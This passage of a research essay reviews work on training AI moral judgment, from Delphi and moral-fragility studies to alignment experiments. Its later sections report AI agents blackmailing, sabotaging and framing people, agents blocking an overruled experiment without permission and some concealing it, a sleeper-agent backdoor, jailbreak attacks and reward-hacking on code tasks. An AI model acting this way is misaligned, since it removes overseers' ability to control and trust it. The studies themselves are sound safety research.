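No published experiment seems to have trained a model further on court opinions and then measured its moral judgment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that most existing tests measure how well models perform legal tasks, not whether they obey the law themselves.

The closest safety-related result is about overconfidence. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model before and after further pretraining on legal text. After the training, both models were more accurate when they had either no documents or all the documents they needed, but did worse when some of the evidence was missing and they should have declined to answer. The models may have learned from legal text to sound decisive, since judges have to reach a decision even when the evidence is poor. But the training text also included material other than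 court opinions, so this explanation is uncertain.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned models on mixtures of correct and incorrect legal data and graded their answers from excellent to dangerous. When 25% of the data was obviously wrong, 99% of the answers were acceptable or better. That share fell to 59% when 75% of the data was obviously wrong, and to 10% when 90% was. When the errors were subtle, it was 90% with 75% wrong data and 15% with 90% wrong data. This suggests that a small share of bad examples may do little damage, but overruled and unjust opinions differ from the errors in this study because they are usually well argued and a court once endorsed them.

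### Decisions from other institutions

Professional ethics boards avoid some of these problems because they ask directly whether conduct was ethical. The engineering board whose decisions McLaren used publishes the facts, the relevant parts of its code, its reasoning and its conclusion. It generally takes the facts as given, so disputes about evidence rarely decide the outcome, but the facts also go untested. The board's collection of decisions is tiny compared with the records of a national court system. Its code covers only one profession, so a model would need cases from elsewhere to learn which duties apply more widely.

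Clinical ethics consultations concern harder personal choices, such as whether to continue life support for a patient who can no longer speak. Consultants usually give advice and leave the decision to the patient, family or doctors, so a record may contain several acceptable options and no verdict. Most of these records are confidential. Authors often shorten and alter published cases, which can remove the details that made a case difficult.

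Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. It publishes detailed reasons, often including the views of a minority of its members, and considers human rights standards as well as Meta's own rules. Its cases resemble some of the decisions an AI system makes about harmful content. However, the board selects very few appeals and favours difficult and important ones, so its cases are probably even less typical than a court's. Meta also created the board and wrote most of the rules it applies, so its decisions have a much weaker claim to democratic legitimacy than a court's.

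## Training on everyday moral verdicts

People constantly judge one another's conduct, from unpaid debts to loud phone calls. These everyday verdicts cover a wider range of questions than the decisions of courts and professional boards. They also usually address whether the conduct was right, whereas many court and board decisions depend on procedure. Around 2020, researchers began collecting everyday verdicts in large numbers by copying them from internet forums and paying online workers to write more.

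### Who judged and what they recorded

Many of the collections draw on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict they were part of. Readers reply that the writer is at fault, the other person is, everyone is or nobody is, or they ask for more information. The facts come only from the writer.

The Scruples dataset contains community judgments on about 32,000 real anecdotes. It also has short dilemmas in which paid workers picked the less ethical of two actions. The ETHICS benchmark has separate parts for justice, duties, virtues, welfare and commonsense morality. The commonsense part combines scenarios of one or two sentences written by paid workers with longer ones from Reddit. To avoid disagreement, the benchmark excludes divisive subjects such as mercy killing, so each scenario has a single label. This supplies the clear cases that court records lack, but a model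 trained only on them sees no hard ones during training.

Two other collections record something closer to reasons. For Social Chemistry, workers read 104,000 situations from sources such as the forum and an advice column, and wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". Moral Stories turns some of these rules into short narratives. Each narrative has a situation, a person's intention, one action that follows the rule and one that breaks it, and the consequences of both. The two actions give a pair of cases with the same background and opposite verdicts.

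*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) combined these collections with a set of offensive social media posts to make the Commonsense Norm Bank. It has 1.7 million examples but far fewer independent judgments. About 87% of the examples come from Social Chemistry. There are roughly five for every rule of thumb in that collection, because the researchers restated the rules as questions, added context and wrote negated versions.

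The conversion removed most of the reasons. A typical example pairs an action with a phrase such as "it's rude". The researchers kept the actions, situations and intentions from Moral Stories, but not the rules or consequences. They kept the source collections' verdicts unchanged, and most of the people who gave those verdicts were educated white Americans.

### What Delphi's accuracy measured

Jiang and colleagues used the Norm Bank to train Delphi, a system that answers questions about everyday conduct. They started from a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained on common-sense questions. After they put a demonstration online in 2021, the public sent it more than four million queries.

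*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi was right on 92.8% of held-out examples. Three workers checked each answer in a sample of 1,000, and the majority decided whether it was acceptable. GPT-4, which had no training on the Norm Bank, scored 79.5%.

Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on only 0.1% of its data, about 1,400 examples, and 93.2% when trained on all of it. The model had probably learned most of the relevant norms in pretraining and needed the first examples mainly to learn how to answer.

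The kind of example also mattered. Training on bare actions such as "speaking" gave 87.1% accuracy, while training on a mixture that included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7% with one-seventh as many examples. Bench-Capon's networks had similarly improved more from better-chosen cases than from additional ordinary ones.

For a harder test, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that added context to simple actions. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Its accuracy was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's. When added context made people's judgments harsher or milder, Delphi's judgments always moved in the same direction and matched the size of the change 74.5% of the time. This is much better evidence of moral sensitivity than the held-out score, because a model that responded only to the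 main action would have failed.

Other queries exposed gaps in what Delphi had learned. It classified "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, but "mass genocide in the name of the greater good" as negative. Anyone weighing the deaths against the supposed benefit would give both the same verdict. Delphi may have learned that a worthy purpose often excuses an act, but not how much harm it can excuse. Jiang and colleagues say that such extreme trade-offs were rare in the Norm Bank.

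They also tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people. Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements when they were worded like "poor people have the right to own property", but only 0.2% when the researchers changed "have" to "should have". Without "should", it rejected about 6% of the statements about groups defined by wealth or class. The rewording can change the meaning, since the first version could be read as a claim about how countries actually treat poor people. Even so, leaving out "should" might change Delphi's answer about someone's rights.

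### Describing opinion and giving advice

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) objected that Delphi turned a description of opinion into advice. A survey can report that 80% of people call an act rude, but Delphi answers "it's rude" or "you shouldn't", which tells the user how to behave. Conflicting opinions are useful in a survey, but a single verdict overrides some of them, and a group's average view can be wrong. Talat and colleagues think people work out their ethics through debate and dissent, which an average leaves out.

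They also found that many of Delphi's verdicts were not moral ones. One was that it's bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is health advice. Another was that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Training on such labels doesn't teach a model to distinguish "this will hurt you" from "this wrongs someone else".

In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that they wanted only to describe common moral views, and that conclusions about how people should act would need further argument. They compared their method to one Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher looks for patterns in many people's judgments. In 2025, they defended the broad mixture of norms by citing psychologists who see no coherent boundary between moral rules and social conventions. They added that Delphi was not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

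The reply adequately explains what Delphi's developers intended, but the answers are still a problem because they don't specify whose opinion they describe. An answer such as "Most of the American workers we asked would call this rude" would be a description. The distinction also limits what Delphi can show about case-based training, because a model could predict opinion accurately by learning the respondents' prejudices as well as their reasons.

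### Adding principles to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues also tried two ways to move Delphi towards Rawls's reflective equilibrium. For one, called Delphi+, they collected new judgments on 78,131 queries from the public demonstration, many about race, gender and other identities. Adding these judgments to the training data cut the error rate on the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The hybrid system checks Delphi's verdict against other verdicts. It rewrites the query in several ways and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Delphi gives a verdict on each version and part. The system also applies rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill", using another model to infer what the act would involve. It then identifies contradictions between the verdicts, searches for the best set without any, and takes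 a majority vote within that set. Delphi's verdicts on the full query and its paraphrases have three times the weight of the others.

The hybrid corrected the verdict on genocide. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of morally charged queries that had been difficult for Delphi, but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. Like Dworkin's ideal judge, the hybrid can treat a verdict as a mistake because it does not fit the rest. But people chose the principles and wrote the rules for applying them, so the improvement does not show that Delphi had learned to reason from its examples.

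### Training a model to follow one theory

Delphi's training data mixed many moral outlooks. *MoralReason* instead trained separate copies of a small Qwen3 model to follow one ethical theory each. In each scenario, human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better. Claude Sonnet 4 then reasoned through the scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, who asks what an act shows about a person's character. The action Claude chose under each theory became the correct answer for that theory.

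During reinforcement learning, the model earned 3 points for choosing the labelled action, and lost 1 for choosing the other action or 3 for an unclear answer. Its reasoning earned 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the theory, up to 2 points. The model could earn this bonus by mentioning duties without using them in its argument. The choice of action still mattered more, because a wrong choice with the full keyword bonus earned 1 point and a right choice with no bonus earned 3.

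Before this training, the model's alignment score was 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 for each of the other theories. Training raised the utilitarian copy's score to 0.964 and the deontological copy's to 0.657, but the virtue-ethics copy's score fell. *MoralReason* suggests that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, leaving little to teach. A score of 0.586 still leaves plenty of room for improvement, so this is not a full explanation. Claude's virtue-ethics labels may also have been harder to predict, because judging character often depends on details that a short scenario leaves out.

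The gains in alignment score are hard to interpret. If s is the share of choices that match a theory and τ is a constant, the theory's score is e^(s/τ) divided by the sum of e^(s/τ) for all three theories, rather than s itself, so the three scores always add up to 1. A small τ turns modest differences in s into large differences in score. The published scores imply that τ was at most about 0.24, and therefore that the original lead for virtue ethics was at most 25 percentage points of actual choices. The reported results are also each copy's best scores on the test scenarios during training. The deontological copy peaked halfway through training and then declined.

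*MoralReason* calls its test out-of-distribution because none of the 50 test scenarios were among the 119 used in training. But both sets came from the same collection, used the same two-option format, and were labeled by the same model. This makes it a held-out test, much closer to asking about another pharmacist than about the accountant.

The result could also reflect a surface pattern. In the evaluation data, the first option matched deontology in 74.7% of scenarios but utilitarianism in 58.5%. If the options always appeared in the same order, a model could have become more "utilitarian" partly by choosing the second one more often. Shuffling the options would test this.

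Even perfect scores would show only part of moral judgment. Applying a theory consistently is a skill, but the model may not have learned it from the 119 scenarios. Pretraining had already exposed it to a great deal of writing about utilitarianism, so the training may have taught it to adopt a familiar role. A version of the model without this training, instructed to reason as a utilitarian, would provide a useful comparison. The model also never had to decide whether the theory gave the right answer. A person with good judgment may follow utilitarian reasoning about hospital budgets but reject it when it supports framing an innocent man.

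### Verdicts that depend on how the story is told

A model with stable moral judgment should give the same verdict on the same conflict however it is described. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They had a language model rewrite 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in 11 ways each. Some rewrites changed a trivial detail, such as the weather. Others changed the point of view or added a persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

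Four models then judged the posts: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict. These are the average shares of verdicts that changed:

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same post judged again) | 8.3% |
| Surface details | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remarks | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
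| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions to give a verdict | 55.0% |

Surface edits changed verdicts no more than asking again did, which rules out the simplest kind of surface pattern, in which the verdict depends on details like the town or the time of day. Point of view mattered much more. Retelling the post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and a neutral first-person version changed 21.3%. Both tended to make the models blame everyone or no one more often, instead of one person.

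Asking for the explanation first had a similar effect, raising verdicts of shared blame or no blame from 15.2% to 20.5%. Reasoning before choosing may have led the models to account for more of each side's case, but the experiment has no independent standard of correctness, so it cannot show whether the explanation improved the verdict.

In one post, a man described trying to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three models switched to blaming him. The new ending does not change how he treated her, though it might reveal something about his attitude.

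Some of the figures probably overstate the problem. The point-of-view rewrites also removed the forum's vocabulary, and the researchers tailored the instructions to each format. Someone can be "at fault" without being an "asshole", so the models were answering a slightly different question. A neutral narrator may also deserve more trust than someone defending their own conduct.

The last three rows of the table come from only 100 original posts, chosen to include equal numbers of four verdicts. Verdicts that blamed the other person made up over half of the full set and were the most stable, so the smaller sample has a larger share of unstable verdicts. In the full set, rewriting changed about half of the verdicts that blamed everyone or nobody, but only 8.9% of those that blamed the other person. The models seem least stable where people might also disagree, although nobody tested this by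 asking people to judge the rewritten posts.

When the models were not told to judge, they mostly offered support and practical advice. They blamed the writer in 9.2% of answers, compared with 38.2% when they had to give a verdict first. Another model sorted these free-form answers into categories, and human checkers agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, so the 55.0% in the table is rough, but the drop in blame is large. A developer who tested a model only on labelled verdicts could greatly overestimate how often it would tell users they had behaved badly.

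These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be more consistent. Longer reasoning did not eliminate the inconsistency at the time, since four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

### Are the models or the tests at fault?

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar based their criticism of moral evaluations on a survey of 69 papers. For MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark that goes beyond matching verdicts, philosophers listed points that a good analysis of each dilemma should include, and an AI judge checks which points a model's answer covers. Strong models covered only about 60% to 75% of them, which looked like evidence of poor moral reasoning.

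Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the models' low scores were partly due to the test. It compared the models' answers to dilemmas, which each develop one line of thought, with the philosophers' lists of everything that might matter. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists, three leading ones included 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.0% on this task, compared with 70.9% when it answered the dilemmas.

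They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general enough to fit most good answers. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is a good objection to treating the original scores as a measure of moral ability, especially since no humans had answered the dilemmas for comparison. It is weaker evidence that the models reason well, because broader criteria are easier to meet. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. On the list-writing task, the old Mistral 7B reached 85.7%. When such different models perform almost equally, the test may mainly measure whether they know the usual moral considerations.

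Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the models or only the philosophers listed, and the models had 2.26 times as many. But most of the extra points were general advice about reasoning, such as separating facts from assumptions. For consequences, duties and role obligations combined, the counts were close, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers.

The two 2026 papers are compatible because they test different abilities. Zhu and Lazar show that models can list the considerations that bear on a dilemma, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva show that a model's verdict can change even when those considerations stay the same. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model might do well on their task and still be swayed by irrelevant framing. Together, the papers suggest that models identify the relevant considerations more reliably than they apply them in reaching a verdict.

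If so, another million short verdicts would probably add little, because they mostly repeat norms that even small models know. Training would have to strengthen the connection between considerations and verdicts. One candidate is advice that works through its reasons, as in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment. Another is to combine pairs like those in Moral Stories, where a different action reverses the verdict, with several tellings of one conflict that share a verdict. Developers could not simply copy the forum's verdict onto every telling, because the forum's readers saw only the writer's version and might have judged differently if the other person had told the story.

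## Alignment training with cases, rules and reasons compared

Researchers can test whether reasons improve moral training by showing a model many examples of the same good conduct and varying how much reasoning comes with them. Kutasov and colleagues came close to this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4, using dilemmas that Claude had written.

### The same conduct with better reasoning

Each of the three tests gave the model a job, a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs on average.

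The researchers then had Claude write and answer similar dilemmas, and used another model to discard any answer in which the AI misbehaved. This left about 10,000 examples, or 30 million tokens, of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. Fine-tuning on them only reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%.

For their next set of examples, the researchers added a paragraph to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) while Claude wrote its answers. The most effective paragraph told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. The researchers deleted the paragraph before training, so the model learned only from the dilemmas and the answers. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the training data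 to 85 million tokens.

Two of the answers show the difference. In an ordinary answer, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats weighs safety against delay, then refuses to sabotage a rival system, mentioning its integrity in one sentence. In an answer written with the extra paragraph, an AI refuses to falsify performance data because that would be deceptive. It also says that the performance measure is unfair and plans to object through proper channels.

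The experiment shows that models learn more from better answers, but not how much of the gain came from the reasons. It is close to a comparison between outcomes alone and outcomes with reasons, since every AI in both sets resists the temptation. But the ordinary answers also contained some reasoning, and the extra paragraph changed the AI's conduct as well as its explanations, because objecting openly is better behavior than merely refraining from sabotage.

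In another variation, the researchers strengthened the temptation by placing instructions to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved answers during training, and this reduced misconduct further. The reason model of precedent may explain why. In that model, a reason that prevails over stronger opposing factors settles more later cases, so an example of honesty under pressure to be ruthless may teach more than an example of honesty when little is at stake.

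### How Claude wrote the advice

The ethical advice was the most efficient training data. Three million tokens of it had the same effect as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma, which was usually a chance to achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.

To produce the advice, the researchers divided Anthropic's constitution into sections and had Claude invent situations that raised each section's principles. Claude drafted a message from the user, then revised it to remove unrealistic habits such as users introducing themselves by name. It then wrote a reply under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, a new copy of Claude read the conversation and the relevant section, and rewrote the reply to fit the section more closely.

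The researchers also left out individual steps. When they skipped revising the user's message, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error of the full process. Misconduct was 19% when they skipped the final rewriting of the reply, compared with 22% before any of this training. The advice format was therefore not enough to reduce misconduct much, even with replies that already followed instructions based on the constitution.

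In one randomly chosen example, a security specialist for a power grid asks about automated defences against cyberattacks. The defences need human approval for any action that might affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The specialist wants to know whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number because it does not know the grid well enough and thinks the company's leaders, and perhaps regulators, should decide. It asks why an automated response in 2019 cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing automatic action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

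This conversation has facts and reasons but no verdict on the user's question. It would add nothing to a dataset of outcomes, although the answer contains a good deal of practical judgment. Clinical ethics consultations often have the same form, so their lack of a single verdict may matter less for training than it first seems.

### Results on less familiar tests

Kutasov and colleagues also used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misconduct than the three tests. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on either 30 million or 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. Its advantage therefore extended beyond blackmail, sabotage and framing.

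Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. This comparison is less controlled because the two models also differed in other ways.

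In a separate experiment, the researchers also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents discussing the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. The stories were not written around the blackmail test, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Their narrators could explain why characters acted as they did, which a bare record of conduct leaves out. But the researchers do not know whether the explanations were essential or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

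According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, while Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. They caution that their tests cover a limited range of misconduct, that most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and that other companies' models may respond differently. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

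More recently, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found other problems in models acting as research agents in a fictional AI laboratory. In the scenario, the agent has objected that an experiment will remove a model's ability to withdraw its consent, and the project leader has overruled the objection. In 100 runs with five Claude models, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, the agent blocked or altered the experiment without permission 39 times, but always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed the intervention in 11.

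Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario to provoke failures, particularly in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates do not indicate how often models would do this in ordinary use. They do show that a model with a perfect score on blackmail can still take other unauthorised actions. The agents had a moral reason to intervene, but learning to recognise such reasons does not by itself teach a model when it has the authority to act on them, just as a judge who thinks a law unjust may still lack the power to strike it down.

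### Long rules against a short rule with cases

Anthropic's advice relied on a long written constitution. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* tests whether cases can replace most of the written rules. It gives the example of a teacher who wants students to practise attacking a simple website built for the class. A model that follows a rule against all cyberattacks would refuse to help, but a case could show the model that the request is acceptable because the target is harmless.

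The long rules covered twelve kinds of harm, from violent crime to election misinformation, and gave guidance on when and how to refuse. The alternative combined a short instruction to "reflect well on social norms and applicable law" with cases relevant to the type of request. The researchers first put each version in the prompts of three open models, then attacked the models with prompts designed to get round their safety training. The models complied with harmful requests six to eight percentage points less often with the short rule and cases than with the long rules. But the two LLaMA models complied least often with neither version in their prompts.

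The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Deepthought-8B, on 500 harmful requests. The models learned from reasoning and refusals generated with the long rules, from reasoning and refusals generated with the short rule and cases, or from a single sentence of refusal. The final method, case-augmented deliberative alignment, used the short rule and cases with reinforcement learning. These are the shares of 313 new harmful requests that each model complied with under attack, averaged over two kinds of attack:

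| Training | LLaMA-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 32% | 66% |
| Plain refusals | 23% | 29% |
| Long rules with reasoning | 27% | 60% |
| Short rule and cases with reasoning | 21% | 55% |
| Short rule and cases, reinforcement learning | 14% | 50% |

In reinforcement learning, the reward r was −1 if the model complied with the harmful request. If it refused, r was a score between 0 and 1 for its reasoning, though in practice the researchers gave 1 for any reasoning and 0 for none. Training maximised the average of r − r̄ − 0.01D. Here r̄ is a running average of past rewards, subtracted to make training steadier. D measures how much the model's distribution of answers has changed, and subtracting it penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

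Across this and two other sets of harmful requests, reinforcement learning reduced compliance under attack from 31% to 15% for LLaMA and from 69% to 53% for Deepthought. The models also answered slightly more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. LLaMA's rate rose from 88.0% to 89.1% and Deepthought's from 88.8% to 91.2%, or about three and six more answers out of 250, respectively. Their scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

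### Did the cases make the difference?

The paper concludes that diverse cases generalise better than a fixed list of rules. The results do not establish this, because the researchers shortened the rules and added the cases at the same time. Small models may just have followed long instructions poorly. A fairer comparison would also test the short version without cases and the long version with them. If the short version had done as well without cases as with them, the improvement would not have come from the cases.

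The comparison also doesn't include reinforcement learning with the long rules. The improvement between the last two rows of the table therefore shows the benefit of reinforcement learning and cannot count as evidence for using cases.

The correct response to all 500 training requests was to refuse. A model could earn the highest reward by refusing everything with a sentence of explanation, and only the penalty for changing its behaviour discouraged this. The models did not start refusing more harmless requests, which is encouraging. But they had no practice at distinguishing harmful requests from acceptable ones that resemble them, a skill the teacher's example requires.

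The reward for reasoning was also easy to obtain. In one supervised training example, which answers a request for the best place to hide a camera to spy on a roommate, the text under the heading "Analysis" is only a standard refusal. Because the reward was for any non-empty reasoning, that answer could get full marks. The researchers chose this reward because they had found that models which refused correctly usually gave sensible reasons, but it cannot teach a model to prefer a good reason to one without substance.

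Training on plain refusals made LLaMA almost as safe under attack as supervised training on cases did. It made Deepthought much safer than any other method did, including reinforcement learning. Without attacks, both models trained on plain refusals refused every harmful request. They also refused many more harmless requests than the models trained to reason, so reasoning seems to have made the models more selective, but it did not always make them safer.

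It is also unclear whether the models reasoned from precedent. The reasoning about a request for an untraceable poison, for example, was that the information could hurt people and might be illegal. The published excerpts contain nothing like HYPO's comparisons with earlier disputes. The cases may have worked as general reminders to be careful.

Rules can also work well without cases. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two 14-billion-parameter models to reason about five safety rules and some general rules about being helpful. They began some of the answers with flawed reasoning, which the model had to correct. If it failed, they told it that the request was harmful and had it try again. They then fine-tuned the original model on the successful answers and used the improved model to produce the next round of data.

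After two rounds, the share of safe responses across six sets of attacks rose from about 21% to 94% for both models. Wu and colleagues used ten times as many safety examples as the experiment with cases, larger models and different attacks, so we cannot conclude from the figures that rules are better. They included both harmless and harmful requests, and found that prompts with safety rules alone made models overcautious. A good mixture of examples may matter more than whether the guidance comes as rules or cases.

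### Guidelines drawn from contrasting cases

Training can also combine cases and rules by having a model work out a rule from labelled cases and then learn to apply it. Common-law judges do something similar when they identify the principle behind a line of decisions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried this with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*.

Each model received a small set of requests, half harmful and half harmless but similar in appearance, and wrote a guideline for telling them apart. The model then applied its guideline to 200 further requests. It received up to eight harmful requests it had failed to refuse and eight harmless ones it had wrongly refused, and rewrote the guideline to fix both kinds of mistake. After four revisions, the model tested all five versions on another 200 requests and kept the best.

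The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 73% to 96% on one set of new requests and from 53% to 97% on another when its own guideline was in the prompt. These scores average its success at handling harmful requests safely and at answering harmless ones. The smallest model gained much less from its own guideline on the first set, scoring 78%. It could still apply a good rule that it had not worked out itself, since it scored 93% with the 8-billion-parameter model's guideline.

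The better guidelines required the model to judge the content of a request, however the user presented it. Weaker ones let the presentation excuse the content. A person can tell by reading a guideline whether it states a holding or a surface pattern. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the guidelines for clarity and for attention to content, and the ratings correlated with performance at 0.78 and 0.94 on the two sets. Each correlation came from only 15 guidelines, many of them revisions of one another, so the exact figures are uncertain.

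The researchers then trained the two larger models on answers written with the guideline and removed the guideline from the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model handled 90% of harmful requests safely, up from 49%, but answered 83% of harmless ones, down from 97%. It also improved on a set of requests from a different source. The other, larger model showed a similar pattern. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the trained models still succeeded 28% to 65% of the time.

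In one instance, the trained model correctly reasoned that a story request was harmless and that it should write the story, but then refused. Further training on pairs of good and bad answers fixed this example. A developer who read only the reasoning, and didn't check whether the verdict followed from it, would have marked the model as correct.

Wang and colleagues relied on labels for harmful and harmless requests, and people usually agree on those labels more easily than on verdicts in hard cases. A precedent corpus would also contain conflicting decisions. If a model treated every conflict as an error in its guideline, it might add exceptions until the guideline fitted every decision without explaining any of them, like the theory that Dworkin's imagined judge rejects in *McLoughlin*.

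### Does ethical training on one topic spread?

Researchers already knew that models fine-tuned on one kind of bad behaviour sometimes begin to misbehave more generally, which is known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the reverse effect. They used a version of the small model Mistral 7B that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training.

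The researchers wrote four constitutions. Three followed consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth described an AI that is subordinate to people. For each constitution, a larger model rewrote answers to harmful requests so that the answers followed it. The researchers then trained some copies of Mistral on 500 of these answers about a broad range of harms, and others on 500 about harassment only or illegal acts only. They also trained every copy on 500 ordinary helpful answers. To test whether the training carried over, they removed examples that overlapped with certain other topics, such as harassment requests that also involved weapons.

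The original model gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests, and even the least successful narrow training reduced this rate by about 56 percentage points. The improvement extended to the topics the researchers had filtered out. However, this part of the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had just become more likely to refuse would also have improved.

A 360-item questionnaire provides better evidence that something more specific had spread. The models said whether they agreed with statements about ethics, such as that people should follow moral rules whatever the consequences. Copies trained on consequentialist answers about a single topic agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and deontological training had the opposite effect. The training requests were the same under each constitution, so the differences must have come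 from how the answers handled them. The results were less clear for the subordinate AI. The original model already agreed with most of the virtue ethics statements.

Del Pinal and colleagues explain these results by proposing that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning selects one of them. This would account for how quickly the effects of training spread, but it also means that the model may not have learned the ethical theory from the examples and may only have adopted a character it already knew. Similarly, training on court opinions might make a model behave like its existing idea of a judge without teaching it much about the decisions.

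How training generalized also depended on the ethical theory. Virtue ethics produced the safest model after broad training, but consequentialism produced the safest one after training on harassment alone. When the researchers trained models only on illegal acts and tested them on misinformation, consequentialism did worse than deontology and virtue ethics, although all three did about equally well after broad training. Developers therefore cannot choose a set of principles based only on results for topics covered in training.

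*Emergent Alignment* (2026) tests whether ethical training can repair a model after harmful training. The model assesses its own conduct against a version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and is then fine-tuned on the results. This restored good behaviour at every stage of the harmful training tested. Four other broad ethical questions worked about as well as Asimov's laws, which suggests that the model had already learned what good behaviour was and needed little guidance from the wording.

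The method failed on a "sleeper agent", a model that misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. Without the trigger, the model answered ethical questions well, so the self-assessment found nothing to correct. The method detected and corrected the bad behaviour only after the trigger had activated it. A model's good verdicts on ordinary cases may therefore not predict how it will behave in a special one.

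### When later training rewards misconduct

Ethical training usually comes before other training, which may weaken it. Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that were first trained on documents about the constitution continued to perform better than the one that was not. This is a fairly easy test of whether ethical training lasts, because the later rewards supported what the documents had taught.

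In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) instead set up a conflict between a model's rules and its rewards. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules, including rules to avoid harm and never to cheat on an evaluation. They then rewarded some copies for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way, and trained others on programming tasks where cheating earned rewards.

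The earlier training delayed the harmful answers but did not prevent them. After 60 steps, the original model answered 82% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 60% for the models that had learned the constitution. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. When the researchers kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on some other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. Training on a version of the constitution without the rule against harm slowed the change just as much, so the delay did not come specifically from that rule.

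The models also learned to cheat on the programming tasks. On other tasks, however, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same rewards, so some of the earlier training had survived outside programming.

Of the harmful answers from models trained on the constitution, 92% contained an argument that its rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was small. The figure was 34% for the original model, which often gave no justification. Pascal accused the Jesuit casuists of arguing in much the same way. A model trained to distinguish precedents could produce such arguments more skilfully, so a developer would need to test whether its distinctions are sound as well as whether it can draw them.

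Khursheed and colleagues also varied the reasons given for the rules. One constitution gave no reasons, a second treated the rules as binding because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from a duty to support American interests. Under the third, for example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The models learned these reasons well enough to repeat them, but the choice of reason made little difference to how much they misbehaved after the later training.

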